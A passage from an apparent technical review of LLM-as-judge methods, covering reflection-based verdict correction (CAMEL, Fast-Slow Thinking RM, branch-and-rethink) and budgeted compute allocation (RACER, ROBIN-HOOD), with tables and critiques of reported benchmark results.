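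Training on text that contains many such checks improves a model's first answer much more than its ability to correct that answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The longer solutions raised final accuracy by 4.05 points on average, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers.

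Reflection has more room to improve a judge's verdict than these later checks had to improve answers in the mathematics experiments. Those first answers followed a chain of reasoning, so a second look mostly repeated work. A judge gives its first verdict before writing any reasoning, so reflection is the first point at which it can do a calculation or compare details.

### How CAMEL rewards a change of mind

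Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3 14B with supervised fine-tuning on preference pairs from chat, code and mathematics, then ran GRPO for one pass over the data. During GRPO, each output consists of a first verdict, a reflection and a final verdict. The reward depends only on the final verdict. The update treats the first verdict as part of the prompt, so only the reflection and the final verdict receive credit.

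Leaving the first verdict out of the update avoids reinforcing mistakes that the judge later corrects. Suppose the label favours B, and the judge starts with A, finds its mistake and finishes with B. The output earns +1. If the update credited the whole output, it would also make the mistaken first verdict more probable.

The drawback is that GRPO does nothing directly to improve first verdicts, and they barely changed. After the full training, they scored 90.5% on RewardBench, 74.8% on RM-Bench and 65.2% on JudgeBench. A version with only the supervised stage and a slightly different prompt scored 90.6%, 72.7% and 64.8%.

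To discourage the judge from repeating itself, Zhu and colleagues use counterfactual prefix augmentation. Each pair appears twice in the GRPO data, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B. For a pair whose label favours B, three strategies would earn these rewards:

| Strategy | First verdict A | First verdict B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first verdict | −1 | +1 | 0 |
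| Always switch | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignore the first verdict and judge correctly 80% of the time | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

Repeating the first verdict now earns no more than tossing a coin. The judge can do better only by comparing the answers.

All the outputs in a GRPO group start from the same forced verdict, so a low average reward is not enough to change the judge's behaviour. Suppose B is correct and the forced verdict is A. If all eight outputs repeat A, they get the same reward and the judge learns nothing. If one switches to B, its advantage is +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. In the group that starts with B, a single switch to A gets −2.65. The judge therefore gains overall from switching because of a real error, but not from switching regardless of content. It has to switch occasionally at the start of training for GRPO to have any switches to reinforce.

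SCoRe's bonus would have no effect in this set-up. Every output in a group gets the same reward for the first verdict, so the bonus would only multiply the final verdicts' rewards by 1 + α and subtract a constant, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. CAMEL instead discourages the judge from repeating its first verdict by making half of the first verdicts wrong.

The judge would never have given many of those wrong verdicts itself. On an easy pair, the forced error is obvious, and correcting it is poor practice for the judge's real mistakes. This mismatch is less of a problem than in Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, because there are only two possible verdicts and one of the two copies always starts with the judge's own. The augmentation changes how often the judge sees each kind of mistake but doesn't leave any out.

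The augmentation also makes the first verdict uninformative in training, where it is right exactly half the time, so the best strategy is to ignore it. In use, the first verdicts that the gate sends to reflection are right 81% of the time on RewardBench and 57% on JudgeBench, so they contain some information that an ideally trained judge would have learned to ignore.

### Corrections before and after training

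Reflection corrected more verdicts than it spoiled. When the trained judge reflected on every case, Zhu and colleagues report a net gain of 77 correct verdicts on RewardBench (2.6 percentage points) and 1,233 on RM-Bench (10.3 points), which has about four times as many comparisons. These gains equal about 31% and 45% of the judge's first-verdict errors. The share of errors that reflection corrected must be at least that high, because the net gains subtract the correct verdicts that it made wrong.

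Some of the corrections depend on a single detail. An RM-Bench question concerns F-centres, crystal defects that give crystals colour. The wrong answer places the trapped electrons where a positive ion is missing, instead of a negative one. The judge first chose this answer by a margin of 1.62, then identified the error during reflection. In a RewardBench problem about the distance from the origin to a parabola, it first chose an answer containing an algebra mistake, by a margin of 4.36. It found the mistake when it worked out the expression itself, and switched to the other answer.

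In a third example, a user asks how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. One answer refuses, and the other explains how to make a sword. The judge first preferred the refusal, by a margin of only 0.13, but reversed its verdict after reflection because the request was harmless. In the demolition example, however, the judge kept its wrong verdict after reflection. The reflection may have only justified the first verdict, or it may have reached the same conclusion independently.

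Forcing the judge to start from each verdict in turn at test time would show how much the first verdict influences the final one. The influence is small if the judge reaches the same final verdict from either start, and large if it keeps whichever verdict it was given. This test needs only two reflections per pair and no new labels, but Zhu and colleagues don't report it.

The table below gives the reported accuracy at different stages of training. Each cell shows accuracy without reflection, followed by accuracy with reflection on every case.

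| Version of Qwen3 14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 81.9 → 83.3 | 71.1 → 73.2 | 62.6 → 65.0 | 71.9 → 73.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.6 → 90.5 | 72.7 → 72.7 | 64.8 → 66.1 | 76.0 → 76.4 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO, no augmentation | 91.2 → 90.0 | 83.5 → 84.0 | 62.9 → 74.2 | 79.2 → 82.7 |
| CAMEL | 90.5 → 92.8 | 74.8 → 84.2 | 65.2 → 71.6 | 76.8 → 82.9 |

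Before GRPO, reflection raised average accuracy by only 1.9 points in the untrained model and 0.4 points after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judge either kept its verdicts or made about as many new errors as corrections. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3 8B gained 5.7 points when it reasoned before giving any verdict. The prompts and benchmarks differ, but the smaller gain from reflection is consistent with an early verdict biasing the reasoning that follows.

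### Whether the augmentation is crucial

When both versions reflect on every case, CAMEL averages 82.9% with the augmentation and 82.7% without it, so the results don't support Zhu and colleagues' claim that the augmentation is crucial. They say the version without it underperforms CAMEL, but the CAMEL row in their ablation table is for the gated judge, which averages 81.1%. The version without augmentation scores 1.6 points higher than that, though it uses more compute because it reflects on every case.

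The small average difference also combines larger differences in opposite directions. CAMEL is 2.8 points better on RewardBench and 2.6 points worse on JudgeBench. The paper's error counts imply that its JudgeBench results cover about 620 pairs, so the JudgeBench difference is about 16 pairs and could easily be chance. The RewardBench difference is less likely to be chance. On RewardBench, reflection lowered accuracy by 1.2 points without the augmentation and raised it by 2.3 points with it, so the augmentation may help a judge avoid changing correct verdicts.

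The comparison also changes the prompt. During training, Zhu and colleagues prompted CAMEL for a first verdict, a review and a final verdict, but prompted the other version for "only a single verdict". To keep the amount of training similar, they gave the other version twice as many outputs per pair. Any difference in the results could come from the augmentation or the prompt. A clean test would use CAMEL's prompt for both versions and let one start from its own first verdicts.

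It is also unclear what the version without augmentation does before giving its single verdict. It scored 83.5% on RM-Bench without reflection, 8.7 points above CAMEL's first verdicts and 1.6 above the gated judge. If it answers in one token, selective reflection has no advantage on RM-Bench, because a judge that never reflects is more accurate and uses less compute.

The judge probably reasons before it answers. Qwen3 models do so by default unless the developer switches this off, and a prompt that asks for a single verdict may not stop them. The RM-Bench scores also suggest that the judge reasons, since supervised fine-tuning raised the score by only 1.6 points and GRPO added another 10.8. If the judge answered in one token, GRPO could only make A or B more probable, which fine-tuning on the same labels already does.

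The JudgeBench results suggest instead that this version wasn't reasoning before its first verdict. Without reflection, it scored 62.9%, almost the same as the untrained model, and reflection added 11.3 points. If it had already been reasoning, its first score should have been higher and the gain from reflection smaller. A limit on output length could explain both results, since CAMEL's reflections average about 1,700 tokens on JudgeBench and 1,200 on RM-Bench, but the paper doesn't mention one. Without knowing how many tokens this version wrote, we can't tell whether it judges quickly or reasons first.

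The ablation does support GRPO itself. Both versions trained with GRPO gained several points on average from reflection, whether or not their training included correcting forced verdicts. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that training on self-correction can work mainly by improving the reasoning.

### Reasoning without a verdict to defend

Leaving the first verdict out of the text can also keep a judge from defending it when it starts to reason. When the gate in Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow Thinking RM triggers reasoning, the system puts the word "tie" where the verdict would have gone. The prompt defines "tie" to mean that the judge can't decide immediately and needs to analyse the answers, so the reasoning starts from uncertainty.

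Training has two stages. The first teaches the judge to give a verdict in one token, using 20,000 preference pairs and two losses:

L = −log σ(P(correct) − P(wrong)) − log(P(A) + P(B))

The first term resembles the Bradley-Terry loss but uses probabilities instead of scores. The difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the term ranges from 0.31 when the judge is certain and correct to 1.31 when it is certain and wrong. This limits the effect of a mislabelled pair, which can produce a much larger penalty under the usual loss if the judge confidently disagrees with the label.

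The second term, the penalty on other tokens, is 0.11 if P(A) and P(B) add up to 0.9 and 0.69 if they add up to 0.5. This penalty trains the judge not to output "tie", even though the prompt allows it, so the gate has to insert the word.

In the second stage, every prompt ends with "tie", and GRPO trains the reasoning that follows. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output in the wrong format. Wu and colleagues kept the stages separate because they expected training to be unstable if it mixed one-token verdicts with long chains of reasoning.

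The second stage hardly affected the first verdicts. For the 8B judge, their accuracy changed by −0.3 points on RewardBench, +0.1 on RM-Bench and +0.7 on JudgeBench. The first stage had a much larger effect on the reasoned verdicts:

| Judge | Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | GRPO only | 89.8% | 85.0% | 55.1% |
| 4B | Both stages | 90.5% | 84.5% | 69.4% |
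| 8B | GRPO only | 87.6% | 83.4% | 70.7% |
| 8B | Both stages | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |

Wu and colleagues write that the 4B judge often gave no definite verdict on JudgeBench, which explains at least part of its collapse there. If the verdicts it did give were as accurate as those of the fully trained judge, missing verdicts in about one case in five would explain the whole difference between the two. Some of the reasoning may have run out of space, because JudgeBench has the longest inputs of the three benchmarks and the evaluation allowed 8,192 tokens for input and output together.

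The 8B results are better evidence that the first stage improves judgement, because the gains are larger on the two easier benchmarks. It is less clear why this stage helps. Wu and colleagues suggest that quick verdicts provide a foundation for reasoning, but the two-stage judge also had more training on preference labels. A fairer comparison would be with a judge given the same extra compute for GRPO.

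### Taking a second look at every case

Branch-and-rethink (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Think Twice*) also makes the judge look twice, in two turns, but without a gate. It is meant to stop judges from spreading their attention over too many criteria and examining none closely.

1. It chooses a few criteria from a list of nine, such as factual accuracy, logical reasoning or safety, and writes a short note on the possible faults in each answer. It doesn't give a verdict.
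2. It reads the answers again with those criteria and notes in view, compares them in detail and gives its verdict. The instructions also rank the criteria by type of task, so that correctness comes before clarity in a factual question.

On RM-Bench, the judge chose 2.5 criteria per case on average. It selected safety awareness in 91% of safety cases and implementation capability in 94% of coding cases.

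Jiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO and gave both turns the same reward, based on the final verdict. Because the first turn contains only criteria and notes, this avoids CAMEL's problem of crediting a wrong first verdict. A correct verdict earns 0, a wrong one −10 and a badly formatted output −100.

The large penalty for malformed outputs makes the judge learn the format first. Suppose four of eight outputs are right, three are wrong and one is malformed. The average reward is −16.25, so even the wrong verdicts are above average and get an advantage of +0.20. The right ones get +0.51 and the malformed one gets −2.62. The update therefore reinforces wrong verdicts as well as right ones until malformed outputs become rare. Without the format check, the judge learned to skip the reasoning and give only the final answer.

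The 8B judge scored 91.0% on RewardBench, 85.0% on RM-Bench and 71.8% on RMB, another preference benchmark. The 14B judge scored 92.1%, 85.9% and 74.7%. Removing the second turn lowered the 14B judge's RMB score by 3.7 points. When both turns were kept but the judge did not choose criteria in the first, the second became a general request to reconsider, and scores fell by up to 2.8 points. So the focus of the second turn seems to matter as well as its length.

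Jiao and colleagues also trained versions of the 14B judge with one, three and four turns, but accuracy peaked at two on all three benchmarks. They suspect that repeated checking leads the judge to flag errors that aren't there. Longer outputs are also harder to train on, because a single reward has to cover more text, so the extra turns might have needed more training.

Wu and colleagues' 8B judge scores 91.9% on RewardBench and 88.2% on RM-Bench, higher than branch-and-rethink at the same size, but the two papers average their scores differently. Jiao and colleagues weight the sections of each benchmark equally, and CAMEL's main results also appear to be averaged this way. Wu and colleagues' overall figures match an average weighted by the number of prompts, so recalculating them with equal weights gives a closer comparison.

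| Judge, reasoning on every case | What comes before the reasoning | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Slow Thinking RM, 8B | The word "tie" | 90.9% | 85.9% |
| Branch-and-rethink, 8B | Nothing, then criteria and notes before the second turn | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| Branch-and-rethink, 14B | Nothing, then criteria and notes before the second turn | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| CAMEL, 14B | A verdict | 92.8% | 84.2% |

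The three methods perform about equally well and use different training data, so the table can't show which is best. It contains no evidence that a judge benefits from having a first verdict to correct. Nor is there evidence that two turns are better than one, since the 8B judge that reasons once performs as well as the one that reasons twice.

The second turn takes a lot of time. On two H100 processors, branch-and-rethink took 9.5 seconds per case with the 8B model and 15.9 seconds with the 14B model, compared with 5.1 seconds for a 7B RM-R1 judge, which reasons once. Jiao and colleagues suggest using the model's uncertainty to decide when a second look is worthwhile, but their first turn contains no verdict, so there is no margin for a gate to measure. A developer would have to ask for a one-token verdict first and then remove it before the judge starts its analysis, as Wu and colleagues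 do.

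## Choosing which judgements get more compute under a budget

Even when reflection lets a judge correct some of its first verdicts, the developer still has to decide which cases to send to reflection, and how many. Reflection helps much more on some cases than on others, and the cases where it helps most are often not the ones where the judge is least certain.

### The arithmetic of a gate

A gate accepts a share a of the first verdicts and sends the remaining share s to reflection. The gated judge's error rate and average cost are then

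error = a × (error rate of accepted verdicts) + s × (error rate after reflection)

cost = cost of a first verdict + s × (average cost of a reflection)

At a threshold of 5, CAMEL accepts 67.3% of its first verdicts on RewardBench, and 3.0% of those are wrong. These errors contribute 0.673 × 3.0, or 2.0 percentage points, to the gated judge's error rate of 5.8%. The other 3.8 points come from the 32.7% of cases that go to reflection. Reflection lowers the error rate on those cases from 19.0% to 11.6% (3.8 / 0.327).

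The table below repeats the calculation for all three benchmarks, using figures from Zhu and colleagues. Net corrections are the number of wrong verdicts that reflection corrects minus the number of right verdicts that it changes to wrong ones.

| Benchmark | Share reflected | Error before reflection | Error after reflection | Tokens per reflection | Tokens per net correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
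| RewardBench | 32.7% | 19.0% | 11.6% | 910 | 12,000 |
| RM-Bench | 41.3% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 1,220 | 6,600 |
| JudgeBench | 66.1% | 42.9% | 38.0% | 1,680 | 35,000 |

Reflection halves the error rate among uncertain cases on RM-Bench but hardly lowers it on JudgeBench, where each net correction takes about five times as many tokens. The JudgeBench figure is imprecise because it depends on only about 20 net corrections.

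A gate should also beat selecting the same share of cases at random. Reflecting on every case adds 2.6 points of accuracy on RewardBench, so reflecting on a random 32.7% of cases would add about 0.8. CAMEL's gate adds 2.4, over 90% of the full gain. On RM-Bench, random selection would add 4.3 points and the gate adds 7.6, about three-quarters of the full gain. The same comparison on JudgeBench would require the number of net corrections, which Zhu and colleagues don't give.

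### CAMEL at three thresholds

Raising the threshold sends more cases to reflection. Zhu and colleagues report three settings for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Threshold | Accuracy | Reflection share | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 3 | 93.5% | 10.2% | 105 |
| RewardBench | 5 | 94.2% | 32.7% | 298 |
| RewardBench | 7 | 94.3% | 74.2% | 560 |
| RM-Bench | 3 | 81.3% | 16.7% | 219 |
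| RM-Bench | 5 | 84.9% | 41.3% | 505 |
| RM-Bench | 7 | 87.2% | 76.1% | 784 |
| JudgeBench | 3 | 65.6% | 34.4% | 610 |
| JudgeBench | 5 | 67.1% | 66.1% | 1,114 |
| JudgeBench | 7 | 66.0% | 89.8% | 1,459 |

Going from 5 to 7 nearly doubles the tokens on RewardBench but adds only 0.1 points of accuracy. On RM-Bench, the same change adds 2.3 points. On JudgeBench, accuracy falls from 67.1% to 66.0% while the judge writes 31% more tokens. The drop is about seven pairs out of 620, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the extra reflection helped on this benchmark.

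A threshold also doesn't hold compute to a fixed budget. With a threshold of 5, the judge writes almost four times as many tokens per case on JudgeBench as on RewardBench, because more cases fall below the threshold and each reflection is longer.

The accuracies in this table differ from CAMEL's main results, which are 92.4%, 81.9% and 69.1% at the same threshold of 5. Zhu and colleagues don't appear to explain the difference, but it probably comes from the averaging. The main results seem to weight every section equally, while the threshold results seem to weight every comparison equally. Weighting by comparison raises the score when the larger sections are easier, as on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and lowers it on JudgeBench, where half the pairs are knowledge questions.

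Section scores for the 8B Fast-Slow Thinking RM, a gated judge from Wu and colleagues, support this explanation. Weighting every comparison equally, instead of every section, changes the judge's accuracy by +1.0, +2.4 and −3.0 points on the three benchmarks. The gaps between CAMEL's two sets of results are similar, at +1.8, +3.0 and −2.0 points.

The averaging method also affects how CAMEL compares with other judges. With equal section weights, CAMEL at a threshold of 5 scores 81.9% on RM-Bench, and a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge that writes about 1,100 tokens per case scores 81.5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that CAMEL is more accurate, but the 84.9% score for CAMEL is averaged differently from the RM-R1 judge's score. Matching a judge more than twice its size with less than half the tokens is still a good result. CAMEL's first verdicts alone score 74.8%, below the RM-R1 judge's score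 on this benchmark, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as comparable or better.

### Savings in time

Token counts are only a rough guide to waiting time, so Wu and colleagues also timed their judges. The 8B judge took 117 milliseconds to give a first verdict and 27 seconds to give a reasoned one. The 4B judge took 47 milliseconds and 21 seconds. The next table compares the gated 8B judge with the same judge reasoning about every case, on one A100 processor.

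| Benchmark | Gated | Always reasoning | Time saved | First verdicts accepted | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 11.9 s | 21.2 s | 44.0% | 46.4% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 16.3 s | 25.1 s | 35.2% | 35.9% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 29.0 s | 32.1 s | 9.5% | 8.4% | 6.2% |

Accepting a first verdict takes almost no time, so the fraction of time saved is close to the share of verdicts accepted. The token savings are smaller because the accepted cases would have needed less reasoning than average. On RM-Bench, the judge saved 35% of the time but only 22% of the tokens, which is odd because decoding time should depend mostly on the number of tokens. The timing test may have used a different sample of cases.

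These times were measured with a batch size of one, so the processor handled one case at a time. Training systems usually judge many cases together, and a batch that waits for its slowest case saves hardly any time. With RewardBench's mix of cases, the gate would accept every verdict in only 0.2% of batches of eight. Serving software that starts a new case as soon as another finishes would keep much more of the saving.

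Wu and colleagues also measured how much time prefix reuse saves. When the judge starts to reason, it processes only the added word "tie" and reuses its results for the rest of the input, which is 598 tokens in a typical RewardBench case and 1,659 in a typical JudgeBench case. This cuts the wait for the first reasoning token from 94 to 36 milliseconds, but the reasoning takes about 27 seconds, so the total time falls by only 0.2%. Prefix reuse would help more with very long inputs or very short reasoning.

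This gate catches 96% of the errors that reasoning could fix, but partly because it sends 61% of all cases to reasoning. The next table compares its accuracy with that of random selection at the same share on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Sent to reasoning | First verdicts only | Random selection | Actual gate | Always reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 53.6% | 87.5% | 89.9% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
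| RM-Bench | 64.1% | 80.3% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| JudgeBench | 91.6% | 65.1% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 72.4% |

The gate beats random selection by 2.1, 2.5 and 1.2 points. On JudgeBench it accepts only 59 of 700 first verdicts, so it can't save much compute or do much better than random selection.

The 96% capture rate is based on 1,523 fixable errors, the lower of Wu and colleagues' two counts. With the higher count of 1,803, the rate would still be at least 88%, because the gate accepted only 214 wrong verdicts.

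### Gain per token

Uncertainty measures how likely the first verdict is to be wrong, but the value of reflection also depends on how likely it is to correct that verdict. Let e be the chance that the first verdict is wrong, f the chance that reflection corrects a wrong verdict, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The expected gain in accuracy is

g = e × f − (1 − e) × h

The following invented cases show how different the gain can be from the uncertainty.

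| Case | e | f | h | Gain (points) | Tokens | Gain per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally popular poems | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| An obscure fact | 40% | 30% | 15% | 3.0 | 1,500 | 2.0 |
| A proof with one faulty step | 30% | 70% | 5% | 17.5 | 1,600 | 10.9 |
| A short calculation | 15% | 90% | 2% | 11.8 | 400 | 29.5 |

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a gate that selects the most uncertain cases for reflection chooses the poems and the obscure fact, for a total gain of 3 points. Reflecting on the proof and the calculation instead uses almost the same number of tokens and gains 29.3 points.

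The best rule is to reflect whenever the expected gain per token exceeds a threshold λ, which the developer sets so that reflection uses up the budget. In the example, the rule selects the proof and the calculation for any λ between 2.0 and 10.9 points per 1,000 tokens.

For a given λ, the rule picks every case where gain minus λ × cost is positive, so no other selection has a higher total of gain minus λ × cost. A selection with a larger gain at the same or lower cost would have a higher total, which is impossible, so the rule achieves the largest gain possible for the compute it uses.

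*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to mathematics problems. The models can answer each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and take a majority vote. The researchers sampled 48 answers per question to estimate accuracy at each setting, then chose the setting that maximised accuracy minus λ × compute. Raising λ never increases total compute, so a binary search finds the λ that fits a given budget.

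Contrary to their claim, this doesn't always solve the budget problem exactly, because a case can't receive half a reflection. If the only case that would benefit from reflection needs two units of compute and the budget is one, the budget goes unused. Over thousands of cases, the loss is negligible.

The allocation that was best in hindsight gave a single attempt to both the easiest and the hardest questions, because the model already got the easiest right and got the hardest wrong however often it tried. Most of the extra compute went to questions of medium difficulty. A gate that gives the most compute to the hardest questions would therefore waste much of its budget.

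In practice, nobody knows the gains in advance. Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the best setting from 16 features, such as the question's length and the model's uncertainty in one quick attempt. On 200 competition problems, with an average budget of three attempts, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 57.5% with the classifier, 53.4% with random allocation and 58.6% with the hindsight allocation.

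These results may not carry over to new questions. Each training run held out 40 questions, and accuracy on such a small sample should vary by several points between random splits. The reported variation is 0.1 points, so the scores probably include questions from the training set.

CAMEL's results give a rough estimate of gain per token for judges. Each extra case that a higher threshold sends to reflection adds some tokens and, on average, some accuracy. Dividing one by the other gives the net corrections per 100,000 tokens:

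| Margin of the first verdict | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 17 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 to 5 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 0 | 8 | −3 |

On RewardBench and RM-Bench, the gain from reflection falls as the margin grows, so the margin is a useful guide to which verdicts to reflect on within each benchmark. It is a poor guide across benchmarks, because reflecting on fairly confident RM-Bench verdicts, with margins from 5 to 7, yields more per token than reflecting on the least confident JudgeBench verdicts.

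Suppose a developer is willing to use up to 20,000 tokens per net correction, or at least five net corrections per 100,000 tokens. The best available settings are a threshold of 3 on RewardBench, 7 on RM-Bench and no reflection on JudgeBench, where the judge is least certain. With equal numbers of cases from the three benchmarks, these settings give an average accuracy of 81.5% with 297 tokens per case, compared with 80.1% and 311 tokens for a threshold of 3 everywhere. These settings were chosen with the results already known, whereas a developer would have to estimate the gains from labelled cases of each kind.

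### A router that learns where reasoning pays

Zhang and colleagues use labelled cases to learn these differences. Their method, RACER (robust adaptive cost-efficient routing), trains a small neural network called the router to decide whether the judge should reason. They ran their Qwen3 judges on 40,000 preference pairs, with and without reasoning, and recorded the tokens used and whether each verdict was right. The router decides from embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise text) of the prompt and the two answers. It can therefore learn that reasoning helps on proofs but not on trivia, even if the judge is equally unsure about both.

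The embeddings come from a 4B-parameter model, so producing them takes about as much compute as a first verdict from a 4B judge. Zhang and colleagues count only the judge's tokens, which understates the compute routing needs, especially for their 1.7B judge.

A simple version of the router maximises accuracy while keeping average compute below a budget C, where 1 is the compute used by a judgement without reasoning. This version can exceed its budget under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those in training. On WildGuardMix, a set of safety prompts, a judgement with reasoning uses 3.4 times as much compute as one without, so a budget of 2 allows reasoning on 42% of cases. On another dataset, OffsetBias, the ratio is 4.7, and reasoning on 42% of cases brings average compute to 2.5, a quarter over budget.

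RACER guards against this by planning for the worst case within a set of possible changes. Let p be the training data, with equal weight on every pair, and let q be the same data with different weights. The set contains every q for which

KL(q‖p) = ∑ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) ≤ δ

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a larger δ allows larger shifts. RACER maximises accuracy under the weights that make accuracy lowest, and keeps the cost within C under the weights that make it highest. Both sets of weights have a simple approximate form:

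weight for accuracy ∝ exp((r̄ − rᵢ) / T)

weight for cost ∝ exp((cᵢ − c̄) / T)

Here rᵢ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, cᵢ is the compute used on the case, and r̄ and c̄ are averages. A lower temperature T puts more weight on the bad cases, and RACER can use a different T for each formula. Suppose half the cases use 2 units of compute and half use 6, so the average is 4. With T = 4, the 6-unit cases get 2.7 times the weight of the 2-unit cases, and the weighted average rises to 4.9. To keep that average within a budget of 4, the router has to choose reasoning less often, which leaves room for a later mix of cases that needs more compute. Reweighting protects only against changes in the mix of training cases, not against new kinds of case.

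Training repeats two steps, known as primal and dual updates.

1. With λ fixed, the router becomes more likely to choose reasoning where the gain is worth the price. Before the neural network approximates it, the ideal probability of reasoning is σ((v × gain − λ × w × extra cost) / β), where v and w are the case's weights for accuracy and cost relative to its weight in the training data. The number β controls how random the decision is. As β approaches zero, the router follows the gain-per-cost rule exactly.
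2. If the weighted cost is above the budget, λ goes up. If it is below, λ goes down, but never below zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the ideal router is unique and that this procedure converges to it, but the guaranteed rate of convergence is too slow to matter. With their β of 0.005 and a maximum cost of 10, the proof guarantees that the error in λ falls by a factor of 2.7 only after about two million updates, and their training runs have at most about 37,500. The proof also relies on an assumption about the set of possible routers that doesn't hold for neural networks. The case for RACER therefore rests on its experimental results.

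The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench with a budget of 4, followed by the actual cost. The other three routers are existing methods for choosing between language models.

| Router | 1.7B judge | 4B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench-KNN | 71.3% at 2.6 | 84.1% at 2.5 | 86.8% at 2.6 |
| RouteLLM-MF | 69.4% at 3.8 | 84.7% at 3.4 | 88.2% at 4.1 |
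| M-IRT | 71.6% at 3.4 | 84.3% at 2.7 | 88.9% at 3.4 |
| RACER | 72.2% at 3.6 | 85.8% at 3.4 | 90.0% at 3.9 |

RACER is the most accurate in every column, but for the 1.7B and 8B judges it uses more compute than the runner-up. The fairest comparison is for the 4B judge, where RACER beats RouteLLM-MF by 1.1 points with the same compute. None of the other routers uses the margin, so the table doesn't show whether a learned router is better than the much simpler gate in CAMEL.

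Zhang and colleagues switched off the protection against higher compute use in these tests. They examined it separately by training routers on one dataset and testing them on OffsetBias with a budget of 2. After training on WildGuardMix, the router with compute protection consistently stayed within the budget but was less accurate than the unprotected one. After training on Magpie Ultra, where reasoning uses 11.2 times as much compute, every router stayed within the budget, and the one with only accuracy protection did best.

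The right kind of protection therefore depends on whether future cases will need more or less compute, which a developer may not know. But compute is easy to monitor, because counting tokens needs no labels. A developer could raise λ whenever token use exceeds the budget, without planning for the worst case. Accuracy is harder to protect, because a drop goes unnoticed until somebody labels new cases.

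Zhang and colleagues also tried a much simpler router. They prompted the 4B judge, with reasoning off, to decide whether each case needed reasoning. It selected reasoning almost every time, so this method used about as much compute as reasoning about every case.

### Sharing out repeated scores

Some judges score one answer at a time, and their scores vary from run to run when they sample their output at random. Averaging n independent scores, each with variance σ², reduces the variance to σ²/n. A developer with a fixed number of queries then has to decide how many to use on each answer.

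Giving each answer a share of the queries proportional to its score variance minimizes the largest variance among the average scores. Suppose three answers have score variances of 4, 1 and 1, and the budget is 60 queries. With 20 queries each, their average scores have variances of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. With 40, 10 and 10 queries, all three variances are 0.10, so the largest is half what it was with equal shares.

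*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) turns this rule into an algorithm called ROBIN, which always sends the next query to the answer with the largest σ²/n. The variances are unknown in practice, so a second version, ROBIN-HOOD, estimates them in two phases.

1. In a warm-up, it scores every answer the same number of times and estimates each variance.
2. It then follows ROBIN's rule, using a deliberately high estimate of each variance in place of the true value. The estimate starts well above the measured variance and moves towards it as scores accumulate, so the algorithm is less likely to neglect an answer whose early scores happened to agree.

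Saha and colleagues tested the method in a simulation using 1,000 answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano rated every answer 30 times on each of four qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and the simulation drew its scores from these ratings. They measured success by the largest error in any answer's average score.

With 50,000 queries, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error averaged 0.32 over the eight combinations of judge and quality, compared with 0.43 for equal shares. Saha and colleagues conclude that ROBIN-HOOD reaches the same error as equal shares with about half as many queries. This is roughly right on average, since equal shares reached 0.31 with 100,000 queries. But ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 queries matched or beat equal shares with 100,000 in only four of the eight combinations.

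The warm-up limits where the method is useful. It took about 20 queries per answer, so a developer who planned to score each answer five times would run out of queries before it ended. With a shorter warm-up of about 11 queries per answer, the error leveled off, and at 50,000 queries it was almost the same as with equal shares. This may be because an answer whose warm-up scores are all identical has an estimated variance of zero, so the algorithm never scores it again. The paper's theoretical guarantee needs a warm-up of about 385 queries per answer in this experiment, which is more than the entire budget.

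The rule also minimises only the error of the worst-estimated answer, not the total error. In the example, the variances of the three estimates add up to 0.30 under both allocations, because equal and variance-proportional shares always give the same total. Making each share proportional to the standard deviation minimises the total, which here gives 30, 15 and 15 queries and a total of 0.27.

Comparisons need a different rule because only the order of the two answers matters. If one answer averages 4.5 and the other 1.2, more queries will rarely change which one wins, even if both scores vary a lot. Variance, like the margin, is therefore only a proxy for how much more queries would help. Saha and colleagues suggest that future work concentrate queries on close comparisons.

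Querying a judge more times makes its average score more precise but doesn't remove bias. Saha and colleagues assume that the random errors in a judge's scores average out to zero, so their "true" score is the judge's own long-run average. If a judge overrates long answers by 0.5 points, that average is 0.5 points too high, and extra queries only bring the estimate closer to it. For a long answer with a score variance of 4, the expected squared error after n queries is 0.25 + 4/n. The error is 0.45 with 20 queries, 0.35 with 40 and 0.26 with 400, and it never falls below 0.25.

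One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. A user asks whether giving ChatGPT information in a chat helps it answer better. The response calls this "training" the model, although a chat doesn't change the model's weights. It also recommends the "Teacher" mode of another model, GPT-J, but that mode seems to be invented. The rationale describes the response as accurate and up to date. More queries won't help if the judge lacks the knowledge to spot these errors.

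## Asking a larger judge, or training a better small one

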